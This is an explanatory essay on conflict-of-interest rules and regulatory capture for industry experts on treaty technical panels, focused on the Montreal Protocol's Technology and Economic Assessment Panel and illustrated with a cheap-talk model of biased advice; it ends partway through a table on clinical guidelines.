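# Conflict-of-interest rules for industry experts on treaty technical panels

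## Treaty technical panels and their members

A treaty technical panel is a body of experts that advises the parties to a treaty, or an international organisation, on scientific or technical questions. The parties are the states bound by the treaty, and they still make the decisions. Some panels estimate how quickly an industry can give up a harmful chemical. Others work out how much pesticide residue people can safely eat, or whether an outbreak of disease has become an international emergency. People at regulated firms, the companies whose products or conduct the treaty restricts or may restrict, have much of the knowledge these panels need. Conflict-of-interest rules determine what these people must declare, when they must step back, and, in some bodies, whether they may serve at all. Governments now face the same conflict-of-interest problem with artificial intelligence, on which the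 United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls ozone-depleting substances, has relied on expert panels almost from the start. Article 6 obliges the parties to review their controls at least every four years and to convene experts beforehand. As the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* explains, three panels now do this work. One covers the atmosphere and another effects on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), deals with industry, assessing which substitutes exist, what they cost and who still uses the old substances. TEAP has about 20 members and draws on five standing technical options committees, for foams, fire suppression, the fumigant methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. It can also set up a temporary task force to answer a single question.

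### From a request to a decision

Every three years the parties refill the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face in complying with the Protocol. Most of the money now goes toward cutting the use of two families of gases used mainly for cooling: hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced them and warm the climate. The parties ask TEAP to estimate how much money the fund needs.

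Delegates negotiate what the panel will study before its work begins. In Nairobi in November 2025, they spent most of a week negotiating the request for the 2027–2029 period. The *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks, describes a long dispute over whether TEAP should estimate the cost of digital tools for refrigeration technicians. Some delegations thought the idea premature. TEAP representatives at the meeting agreed that the subject mattered but warned against giving the panel an unmanageable task. The delegates settled on asking the panel to "take into account" such tools. Kuwait cautioned against conflicts of interest and bias in the task force that would do the work.

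The resulting request, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*, specified much of the method as well as the question. TEAP was to estimate the cost of compliance independently of the Fund's business plan, use cost figures from past projects, and publish its calculations in an appendix.

The task force delivered its report, TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), in May 2026 and presented it to the parties in Bangkok in July. The report estimated the requirement at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), delegates then went through the assumptions one by one. Japan asked about the 19 developing countries that had not ratified the Protocol's HFC amendment, and TEAP conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that all of them would.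 The United States complained of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". China, Indonesia and others wanted the Fund to match the needs that TEAP had identified. The parties could not rewrite the estimate, because TEAP's experts settle their own text by consensus, but they could request further calculations. After five days they agreed on a list of these for a supplementary report.

If a press report, allAfrica's *Rwanda*, is right, the new calculations moved the range only slightly, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties then met in Kigali in November 2026 and agreed on $695 million. That is little more than half of the bottom of the July range, and $335 million of it was left over from earlier years. The amount was the parties' political choice, but it does not by itself show that they ignored their advisers. Several donors had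 argued in Bangkok that the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries could use, and a large carry-over fits that complaint.

At the same meeting in Kigali, the parties followed the experts' suggestion on another matter and approved steam plasma arc, a patented technology for destroying unwanted gases, for concentrated sources. Canada had submitted information on the technology. TEAP's medical and chemicals committee evaluated it and told the parties in Bangkok that they "may wish to consider" approving it for those sources.

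The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the parties but does not decide for them. Under the terms of reference that the parties adopted in 2012, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, TEAP may make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, but it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". It also may not judge national plans or regulations.

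In practice, it is hard to keep technical advice separate from policy. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in Bangkok, TEAP argued for closer alignment between countries' rules on PFAS, a large class of persistent fluorinated chemicals that includes some substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. When the European Union questioned this, TEAP replied that it is always "policy neutral". But a call for regulators to align their rules is hard to describe as anything but a view on policy, even if the technical reasons for it are sound.

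### Four kinds of panel

The treaty's parties appoint TEAP's members, set its questions and receive its reports. They can also reorganise it when they choose, as they did with the medical and chemicals committee in Kigali. Other bodies have closer or looser ties to decision-makers.

The members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are governments, not the scientists who write its reports. These authors assess the published literature. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to check the wording against the underlying chapters. Governments therefore have a say in the IPCC's text that they do not have in TEAP's. The parties to the United Nations climate convention, not the IPCC, make decisions on emissions. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, following an outside review of its procedures.

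An emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) advises the Director-General on whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on the spread of disease, the Director-General convenes the committee from a standing roster of experts and must consider its advice along with other evidence, but makes the determination alone. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although the committee could not agree, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour.

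The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) is an expert meeting that the WHO and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) convene, normally once a year. It is not part of any treaty. Its experts review toxicology and field trials, estimate how much of a pesticide a person can consume daily over a lifetime without appreciable risk, and recommend maximum residue levels for particular crops. Governments consider those recommendations in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, which adopts the limits. JMPR's experts therefore work two steps away from any national law.

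### Who takes part, and as what

People described as "experts" can have very different powers. Panel members see the drafts, debate them and help decide the final text by consensus. At TEAP, a party nominates each member and the parties appoint them for renewable terms of up to four years. Current representatives of a party may not serve.

A firm's employee has much more power as chair of a committee than as a member alongside 20 colleagues. Under TEAP's terms of reference, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the co-chairs of a technical options committee choose its members in consultation with TEAP, schedule its meetings and sit on TEAP themselves. They can also bar a committee member from a defined piece of work.

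An author drafts an assigned part of a report and, at the IPCC, need not sit on the body that approves the summary. Invited specialists supply knowledge that the standing members lack. The 2026 funding task force had two co-chairs, 16 members and one "consulting expert". Three of the members are listed in the report only as independent consultants, with no committee post. Outside experts like these help write the report, but this does not make them members of TEAP.

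Observers watch and sometimes speak, but they take no part in writing the text. TEAP admits no observers to its meetings, though the parties' own meetings are much more open. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026) describes how a Brazilian refrigeration industry association followed the Bangkok talks as an official observer.

A firm can, however, appear before TEAP as a witness. Anyone may present information to TEAP with prior notice, and TEAP may hear the person directly if it thinks this necessary. The witness answers questions and then leaves. A member whom TEAP has excluded from a topic because of a conflict of interest may also answer questions on it. A panel can therefore learn what a firm knows without letting anyone from the firm help decide its conclusions.

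### Serving in a personal capacity

Most panels of this kind appoint individuals rather than organisations. TEAP's members serve "on a personal basis as experts", whoever nominated them, and they may not take instructions from governments, industries or campaign groups.

Suppose a refrigerant manufacturer employs a chemist who sits on the panel. The company may not tell her what position to take. It has no seat of its own, so if she leaves, it cannot send a colleague in her place; a government must nominate her successor. She may not help the company in its dealings with the panel or exploit unpublished information she learns there. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 funding report, the "companies and organisations that employ" TEAP's experts, in turn, do not endorse the technical options under discussion.

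A chemist who serves on a panel still draws her salary from the manufacturer that employs her. TEAP told the parties in Bangkok that they rely on more than 150 volunteers, and somebody has to pay for the volunteers' time. After the meeting, the chemist goes back to colleagues and managers who have a stake in what the panel concludes. A ban on instructions cannot remove that stake or the assumptions a person absorbs over 20 years in one industry. The ban is necessary but rather weak, so panels add other rules to it.

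It can also make employers harder to see. The funding report lists most of its task force by their posts in the TEAP system, such as "RTOC Co-chair", and leaves out who pays them. Readers have to look for that in the members' separate declarations of interests, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes. In hers, a TEAP co-chair who also served on the task force describes herself as an independent consultant who often works for the Protocol's implementing agencies, which carry out projects that the Multilateral Fund pays for. The rules do not forbid such work, but they expressly call for members to disclose it. The example also shows that employers and clients other than regulated firms can have an interest in a panel's answer.

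### How much force advice has

The panels' advice is not binding, and its practical weight depends on what the parties could use instead. In a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties to the Montreal Protocol credited TEAP's assessments with having "assisted the parties in arriving at well-informed decisions". The two outcomes in Kigali are better evidence of influence than this diplomatic courtesy. Governments had their own views about money and gave TEAP's range limited weight, but few of them are likely to have had a rival assessment of steam plasma arc. Two decisions prove little by themselves, but they fit the expected pattern, in which the advice comes closer to determining the decision as the question becomes more technical.

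A panel can also shape a decision without recommending anything. TEAP's fire suppression committee told the parties that supplies of halon 1301, which protects aircraft engines and cargo holds from fire, will run out in about 2035, give or take four years. Aircraft designs now in production will need it for at least 50 years. Australia and Canada based their concerns on the run-out date. The assumptions inside an estimate can also affect decisions. For example, the choice of whether to count 19 countries that have not ratified an amendment affects a total that governments will spend months negotiating. An expert who wanted to bias the outcome would do better to work on such estimates and assumptions than to argue for a conclusion.

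Advice may also gain legal force later. Once the Codex Alimentarius Commission has adopted a residue limit on JMPR's recommendation, a country that conforms to it is presumed to be acting lawfully under World Trade Organization rules. A country that wants a stricter limit may have to justify it scientifically. The JMPR experts do not decide any of this, but their estimate can become central to a trade dispute.

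It matters a great deal who helps write the advice, and the parties cannot solve the problem by keeping industry at a distance. In Bangkok, the fire suppression committee was able to tell them that the aviation industry will not commit to a leading halon substitute without certainty that the substance has a future of 12 to 25 years. Only the industry could have supplied that fact, and it has a large stake in how governments respond. The difficulty in designing a treaty technical panel is getting firms to share what they know without letting them make the decisions.

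## Why panels want experts from regulated firms

To set a phase-out date, governments need to know whether a substitute works, what it costs and how long factories would take to switch. Firms hold much of this knowledge because they make the product, depend on it or have already tried to replace it. Some of it, such as which trial failed and why, is known only to engineers who never had a reason to write it down. If all this holds, a treaty panel without those engineers will give worse advice.

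The early dispute over ozone shows how badly governments can need such knowledge. It centred on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used as spray-can propellants, refrigerants, foaming agents and solvents. In 1975, according to TEAP (2007), the United States Environmental Protection Agency and the CFC and aerosol industry published separate studies of the costs and benefits of controls, and reached opposite conclusions. Four years later, the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each estimated how far the country could cut its CFC use at any price. Rand put the limit at 25 per cent and the committee at 50. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, the policy scholar Edward Parson (2002) explains that supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical authority to rebut industry's claims, so they could not show that such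 cuts were feasible. Both estimates proved far too low. By Parson's figures, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent fifteen years after the treaty was agreed.

There is also good evidence that firms held the knowledge, because regulators depended on them even for safety data. According to *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the EPA checked the safety of CFC substitutes mainly by analysing existing toxicity data and seeking producers' voluntary cooperation.

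It is harder to show that the knowledge passes only through people. In 1979, Rand and the academy committee both surveyed and interviewed firms, and the committee included a few industry experts. Both still reinforced the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. The committee set the higher limit of the two, but two studies are too few to read much into that. Evidently, neither the questionnaires and interviews nor the committee's few industry members brought out what firms' engineers could have worked out.

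Parson argues that no firm wants to lend its best engineers, who are among its most valuable assets, to people who are writing restrictions on its business. When firms do take part, he argues, their advice is usually either too vague to use or a forceful defence of the status quo. The engineers' expertise is therefore a good argument for putting them on a panel only if they and their employers have some reason to share what they know.

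### Engineers on the ozone panels

The 1987 treaty provided that reason. It required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and companies that used them expected further cuts. The cut was especially hard on users in countries such as the United States, which had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans, the one large use that was easy to replace.

Governments hastily organised the Protocol's expert panels late in 1988. The organisers of the technology panel, TEAP's predecessor, soon decided that most of the expertise they needed was in private companies. They set up separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams, aerosols and other uses, and filled them mostly with people from companies that used the chemicals. Trade associations, governments, universities and campaign groups supplied the rest. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) counted 110 experts from 22 countries among those who prepared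 the panel's first report, in 1989, and even more took part in reviewing it.

The panel's two chairs served on behalf of Canada and the United States, so industry did not run it. The U.S. chair, Stephen Andersen, was a senior manager at the EPA and, according to Andersen and Sherman, held that job while he was founding co-chair of both TEAP and its solvents committee.

The groups worked on narrow problems. Electronics manufacturers, for example, used a CFC solvent to wash residue off newly soldered circuit boards. Many eventually switched to water-based cleaning or to soldering methods that left nothing to wash off. Owners of fire protection systems that used halons, another family of ozone-depleting chemicals, could cut emissions by no longer discharging the systems in tests, and could meet remaining needs with recycled gas. Finding solutions like these requires knowing how a production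 line or a fire system runs, and its operators usually know that better than the company that sells them the chemical.

Competing firms do not normally solve technical problems together, but protection from antitrust law allowed them to do so on the ozone panel. Parson writes that the working groups brought more problem-solving capacity to each use of ozone-depleting chemicals than even the largest firms had alone. Members also questioned one another's claims, which is difficult for an outsider reading a company's written submission. This is the best support in the ozone record for the idea that panels can get some knowledge only by including the people who hold it.

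At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs and, with some exceptions, halons by 2000. UNEP reported that they also asked the technology and economic panels for the earliest technically feasible dates for reductions and for the costs. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadlines for industrialised countries forward to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs. The experts had repeatedly told them that reductions could go further and faster than people believed, and Parson judges that these estimates usually turned out to be accurate or slightly cautious. He adds that TEAP had few critics, who called it too timid about as often as too bold.

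It is less certain how much the experts sped up the schedule. Governments were already under pressure to make deeper cuts when they convened the panels, and the experts made it much harder to argue that such cuts were impossible. Companies were also cutting their use faster than the treaty required, and some of that would have happened without any panel. But Parson argues that the panel's members contributed by refining substitutes in the working groups and then urging colleagues across their industries to adopt them.

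For contrast, Parson points to the IPCC's work on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. University and government scientists dominated it, few company experts took part, and he found the results broad, diffuse and technically uneven. The comparison proves less than he suggests, because the two cases can't show how much of the difference in quality came from having so few company experts. The IPCC's subject was also vastly larger, and firms had little reason to help, since most countries at the time, as he notes, charged nothing for emitting greenhouse gases.

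### Who stood to gain

Companies that sent people to the ozone panels expected to benefit. Parson regards help in meeting the new limits as the most important benefit, which went mainly to the firms most dependent on CFCs. Participants also learned where markets were heading and what they might sell during the transition, and individual engineers gained standing among their peers.

CFC manufacturers did not take part at first because negotiators distrusted them for what Parson calls their "long history of obstruction". The panel completed its first assessment before the parties admitted the manufacturers' experts in 1990. This exclusion is the nearest thing to an experiment in this history, and it showed that the panel could produce useful advice without the manufacturers as long as it had their customers. Both were regulated firms, but the customers mainly wanted to escape their dependence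 on CFCs, while the manufacturers had spent years defending the chemicals.

Firms that hoped to profit from substitutes probably contributed to the success. Every producer of an alternative wanted a quick transition, while user firms had reason to resist exaggerated claims because they would bear the cost of moving too fast. But the profits were less concentrated than one might expect. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, notes that a few multinational chemical companies at first controlled the patents on making HFCs. Other companies, including some in developing countries, later patented their own processes. Many solutions involved no patent, and C2ES credits these with limiting demand for new chemicals and providing price competition.

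The interests of substitute makers also happened to fit the treaty's purpose. A company selling HFCs gained from protecting the ozone layer. It had no similar interest in protecting the climate. HFCs warm the climate, and the parties later had to restrict them too. A panel on another technology cannot count on finding firms that profit from reducing the harm.

Even under the ozone treaty, the arrangement sometimes failed. Parson reports that the panels attracted little serious effort and produced weak reports when participants thought they could block further controls. Experts stopped sharing information openly when a judgment seemed likely to determine whether their companies succeeded or failed. He concludes that the private stake must be large enough to attract experts, but not so large that they spend their time manoeuvring for advantage.

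### Industry on one committee today

Producers have long since returned. TEAP's medical and chemicals committee advises on asthma inhaler propellants, among other subjects. UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* page lists its members' declarations of interests, most from early 2026.

Twelve of the committee's 37 members were listed under a company or trade association with a stake in the subject, including the chemical producers Chemours and AGC and the inhaler makers AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline and Cipla. Another six, listed as independent or under their own consultancies, declared consulting or board work for affected businesses. Together, these 18 people made up just under half the committee. Most of the other 19 were retired or came from universities, hospitals, government bodies or environmental consultancies.

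Two of the three co-chairs were in the industry group. One was a senior manager at AGC, and the other was a volunteer director at a Chinese fluorine industry association. Four of the 18 had ties to the corporate group Orbia, whose subsidiary Koura describes itself as the leading supplier of medical propellants. One ran Orbia's propellant business and the other three were consultants. At TEAP, the level above, none of the three co-chairs worked for a chemical producer in early 2025. Their declarations to the Ozone Secretariat list their affiliations as the EPA, independent consulting and a British hospital trust.

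A head count cannot measure influence, and some borderline classifications are debatable, such as counting a professor who has received fees from inhaler companies as an academic. Still, the list shows why the parties tolerate the conflicts. To learn whether an asthma drug will work with a new propellant, a committee needs people who have tried to make it work, and most of them work or have worked for an inhaler or propellant company.

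### A model of biased advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of how much an expert's knowledge is worth when she also wants a particular answer. In the model, a well-informed adviser and a decision-maker want different things.

Suppose a panel must find the shortest workable phase-out time for a chemical. This time, θ, is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 20 years. Before anyone speaks, every value is equally likely. The expert knows θ exactly. After hearing her, the panel chooses a time a and suffers a loss of (a − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The expert's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is her bias, the extra time she wants the panel to allow beyond what is needed. She can say anything without penalty, and the panel cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

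Under these conditions, the panel cannot rely on the expert to report the true figure, θ, exactly. If the panel took her word, she would add b to θ. The panel would expect this and subtract b, so she would add more. The panel can believe her only when she gives a range that contains θ and lets the panel choose the midpoint.

Each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. When θ lies exactly on the border between two ranges, the expert must be indifferent between their midpoints, or she would misreport cases close to the border. Her preferred choice there is θ + b, so θ + b must lie halfway between the midpoints. If the lower range has length L and the upper range length M, the halfway point is θ + (M − L)/4, so M = L + 4b.

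With N ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. They all have to fit on a scale of length 1 and leave some room for the shortest range, so the largest number of messages the expert can credibly send is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The panel's expected loss is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss the panel would suffer with N equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss from unequal ones. Jain and Roy (2026) derive both results in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. They assume that the two sides settle on the most informative pattern. This is not guaranteed, because there is also an equilibrium in which the panel ignores the expert and the expert therefore talks at random. But both sides do better with more messages, so neither has a reason to prefer a coarser pattern.

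An expert who wants one extra year on the 20-year scale has b = 0.05. She can send three different credible messages, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, while four messages would give 1.2. She can say that the phase-out needs less than 2.7 years, between 2.7 and 9.3 years, or more than 9.3 years. The panel's expected loss is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.016. If she wants four extra years, b is 0.2 and she can credibly say only "under two years" or "over two years". The expected loss rises to 0.061. With no advice, the panel would choose the middle of the scale and expect a loss of 1/12, or 0.083.

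| Expert's bias b | In years | Credible messages | Expected loss | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.003 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 0.016 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.031 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.061 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 or more | 5 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 5.8 |

The typical error is the square root of the expected loss, converted to years. A bias of one year increases the panel's error by much more than one year, because the expert cannot convey their precise knowledge to the panel.

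This gives a test for when to replace the insider with a neutral expert. A neutral expert has no reason to shade her report, so the panel's loss is the variance of the error that remains after she reports. If that variance is below 0.016, meaning she is typically wrong by less than about two and a half years, she is a better adviser than an insider who knows the exact answer but has a bias of 0.05. If the insider wants four extra years, the neutral expert can be wrong by almost five and still be the better adviser. Real insiders also make mistakes, so a neutral expert can be somewhat less accurate than these limits and still be the better choice.

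In this model, the panel knows the expert's bias and allows for it, so the harm comes from lost detail. Parson describes firms giving similarly vague and heavily qualified advice before the ozone treaty. An expert who wants more time can be more precise when she reports that little time is needed, because that report goes against her interest.

### What the model leaves out

Most of what the model omits strengthens the case for experts from regulated firms. Engineers can bring test results, and colleagues with similar training can check them, so the panel doesn't have to take an expert's word for what she claims. If she withholds data she plainly has, she gives the panel reason to assume the worst about them.

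Experts on a standing panel also meet the same people year after year. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) extends this kind of model to repeated conversations. In the setting used here, with patient players and agreements that neither side would want to reopen, the decision-maker gets the larger share of the gains from honesty. Reputation can also encourage honesty. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews a model in which some advisers always tell the truth and the others want to pass for one of them. Everyone reports truthfully if that wish is strong enough. The paper also describes work in which several rounds of conversation almost always improve on a single message. These results don't give a figure for a real panel, but together they suggest that 0.016 is too pessimistic for an engineer who values her peers' respect and expects to return next year.

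The model also treats θ as fixed, but the ozone engineers helped to change it by solving problems together, which shortened the time a phase-out needed. A neutral outsider might estimate the original time very accurately and still be less useful than someone who can shorten it.

Other omissions count against the insider. The panel may not know how biased she is, or her bias may grow with the stakes. In Jain and Roy's version, a manager's account of local conditions becomes less credible when the market outlook is good, because she then gains more from expansion. A panel that underestimates the bias will correct for it too little and can end up misled as well as poorly informed.

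The expert in the model also only gives advice, while a member of a real panel helps write its conclusions. If the panel let her choose the phase-out time, she would always pick θ + b, for a loss of b². With a bias of 0.05, the loss would be 0.0025, against 0.016 if the panel only listened to her. With a bias of 0.2, it would be 0.04 against 0.061. Taken literally, the model implies that the panel should let a mildly biased insider decide. At b = 0.5, however, her choice would produce a loss of 0.25, three times the loss with no advice at all, whereas a panel that only listens and knows her bias can ignore her and lose no more than 0.083. Jain and Roy note that capping the expert's discretion works well when conflicts are small. A treaty panel rarely knows in advance how large the conflict is, and the firm has little reason to tell it.

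## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

People make the charge of "regulatory capture" so freely that it often means little more than that a regulated industry seems to be getting its way. A panel with biased members can still give sound advice if their colleagues check what they say, and a panel can mislead the parties even if none of its members has done anything improper.

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In his account, industries want subsidies, barriers to new rivals, curbs on substitute products and help fixing prices.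 They often succeed because a few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. A retrospective in ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign finance and jobs after politics among the producers' tools.

Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, Stigler found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore threatened railways less, and where roads were better.

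The Texas rule is hard to explain except as protection for railways. The national pattern is weaker evidence, because a state that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. Stigler was nevertheless willing to infer a policy's purpose from its effects. By that reasoning, the Montreal Protocol itself looks suspicious, since companies that sold HFCs profited when governments phased out CFCs.

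### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this way of inferring purpose. They define capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

- say what the public interest is, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
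- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and
- show that the industry sought the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The HFC makers' profits do not meet this test, because the rule they profited from also protected the ozone layer.

The hardest part of recognising capture is defining the public interest. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between measuring it by democratic decisions and measuring it by economic calculations of welfare. Carpenter has also suggested, in ProMarket, looking at what legislatures have written into law. A treaty gives a panel a similar standard. If the parties have agreed to phase out a chemical and the panel keeps declaring workable substitutes unworkable, its advice is moving away from what they agreed. The treaty helps much less when the parties disagree, as they do about how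 much money the Multilateral Fund needs.

Requiring evidence of both intent and action makes capture hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss accept that this test may miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common. Even their closest American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, falls short of it. The board controlled entry to the airline business and, by Stigler's count, had admitted no new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Critics told Congress in 1975 that the board served the airlines, but Carpenter and Moss still find proof that the airlines brought this about "elusive".

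The definition requires a consistent or repeated shift, so one bad estimate from a treaty panel is not capture. Panels also only advise, so an industry that skews a report has captured regulation only if the parties act on the report. A firm that had secretly inflated TEAP's 2026 funding estimate would have gained little, since the parties agreed on far less.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a phase-out would bring the public a net benefit of $10 billion, and an industry weakens it until the benefit is $6 billion. This is weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing both it and the body responsible. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence of industry influence on a panel is usually a reason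 to repair the panel rather than abolish it.

Stigler was thinking mainly of firms that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. Both can occur on treaty panels. A company with a patented substitute may want a standard that only its product can meet, while producers of the old chemical may want more time to phase it out. Rivals on the panel have a strong incentive to expose the patent holder, but much less incentive to expose an exaggerated estimate of the time needed if they would all benefit from the delay.

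### Influence that falls outside the test

A firm that shows a panel its failed trials and persuades the members to allow more time has influenced the result, but panels want people from industry for this kind of input. As Kwak (2014) says in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, nobody objects to interest groups using argument and evidence. The influence becomes a problem when the evidence is selective or when the influence comes from something other than argument and evidence.

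Capture differs from corruption. A firm may bribe an official once and change very little. Many ways to capture a regulator are legal, such as offering the prospect of a better-paid job or threatening a lawsuit.

Kwak, a law professor, focuses on what he calls cultural capture. He studied American bank regulators before the financial crisis that began in 2007 and argued that they came to see deregulation as good for the public, partly because of pressures that had little to do with evidence. According to ProMarket's summary, he thinks regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI companies. On a chemicals panel, engineers who trained at the same few firms might all believe a solvent is irreplaceable, even if nobody pressed them to say so.

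Such influence is very hard to prove. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have too many causes to isolate this one. Kwak (2013) says in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the difficult part was telling such influence apart from "plain old ideology". Carpenter and Moss would call a shared outlook capture only if firms had deliberately fostered it for their own benefit and it harmed the public.

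That standard is sensible for accusing an industry but too narrow for designing a panel, because a wrong phase-out date does the same damage whether a firm planted the mistaken assumption or the engineers picked it up at work. The cause does affect which remedy would work. Limits on contact with lobbyists would not change assumptions that members learned 20 years earlier, but recruiting some members from other backgrounds might counter them.

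An industry can also gain control through the sheer volume of material it submits. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens in the United States, where agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule. Well-funded groups send letters, technical memoranda, further comments and petitions for reconsideration. Public interest groups run out of time, money or expertise and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from one side. Wagner writes that to defeat its opponents, the winner "need only wear them down" rather than convince them.

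Wagner argues that information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Unintended capture would therefore fail Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent. Treaty panels can set page limits more easily than American agencies, which have a duty to consider every comment. But TEAP depends on volunteers, while a company can pay people to write submissions full time.

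### Ways to influence a panel

A firm can begin at the nomination stage by helping a sympathetic expert get appointed, even one it does not employ. At TEAP, this would mean persuading a government to nominate the expert. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook that gives drug companies similar advice, which is to identify influential people who can, among other things, "help draft treatment guidelines".

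A panel member can also be tied to industry through an organisation. Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include patient and consumer representatives as well as scientists. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines how often these representatives were active in advocacy groups that receive industry money. It notes that the FDA had paid less attention to such ties than to those of its scientists.

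The agenda matters because experts can answer only the questions they are given. Asking "How soon could every user stop?" will produce an earlier date than asking "How soon could every user stop at no extra cost?" Delegates settle the questions for the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel in advance, so a firm can lobby the delegates before any panel member has had to declare an interest.

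A member who drafts text makes many small choices, such as which trials to describe and which cost estimate to put in the main table. Colleagues can challenge each choice, but they may not have time to redo the calculation. If the panel works by consensus, a persistent member may also get a firm conclusion softened in exchange for agreement.

A firm that controls the evidence can affect the whole panel, including members with no ties to the firm. If only the manufacturer has tested a substitute, it can release the results of successful trials and withhold the rest. The EPA ran this risk when it relied on producers for safety data on CFC substitutes.

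A firm that is making money under the existing rules benefits from delay. Its allies on a panel can delay decisions by asking for another study or reopening a settled paragraph. These requests can also be entirely reasonable. For example, the public account of the Bangkok meeting contains no evidence of an industry plan behind the parties' request for more calculations.

Finally, members may treat a firm leniently in the hope of **later employment**. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, took a senior post at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in such a case but warn that this is far from proof. Many experts on treaty panels already work in industry, so this route to capture matters most for members from governments and universities, and for consultants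 looking for their next contract.

### Do experts with ties give friendlier advice?

Researchers have studied the link between industry ties and experts' conclusions mainly in health, where journals and regulators publish a great many recommendations and votes. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports one of the largest differences, in 31 reviews of research on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Of the 22 reviews with at least one author with ties to the food industry, 18 reached conclusions favourable to the drinks, compared with one of the nine reviews by authors without such ties.

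The reviews' results differed much less than their conclusions. Only four of the 22 reviews by authors with industry ties reported favourable results, while 11 reported unclear ones. Much of the difference in conclusions therefore arose when the authors interpreted their results. A panel does the same kind of work when it turns mixed evidence into a recommendation. Still, 31 reviews are a small sample, and reviewers choose their own topics and methods, which panel members usually cannot do.

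Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, combined studies from across medicine. They compared how often documents recommended a drug or device when their authors had financial conflicts of interest and when they had none. A relative risk of 1.20 means that favourable recommendations were 20 per cent more common in the group with conflicts. The 95 per cent interval shows the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

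| Type of document | Studies | Documents | Relative risk | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
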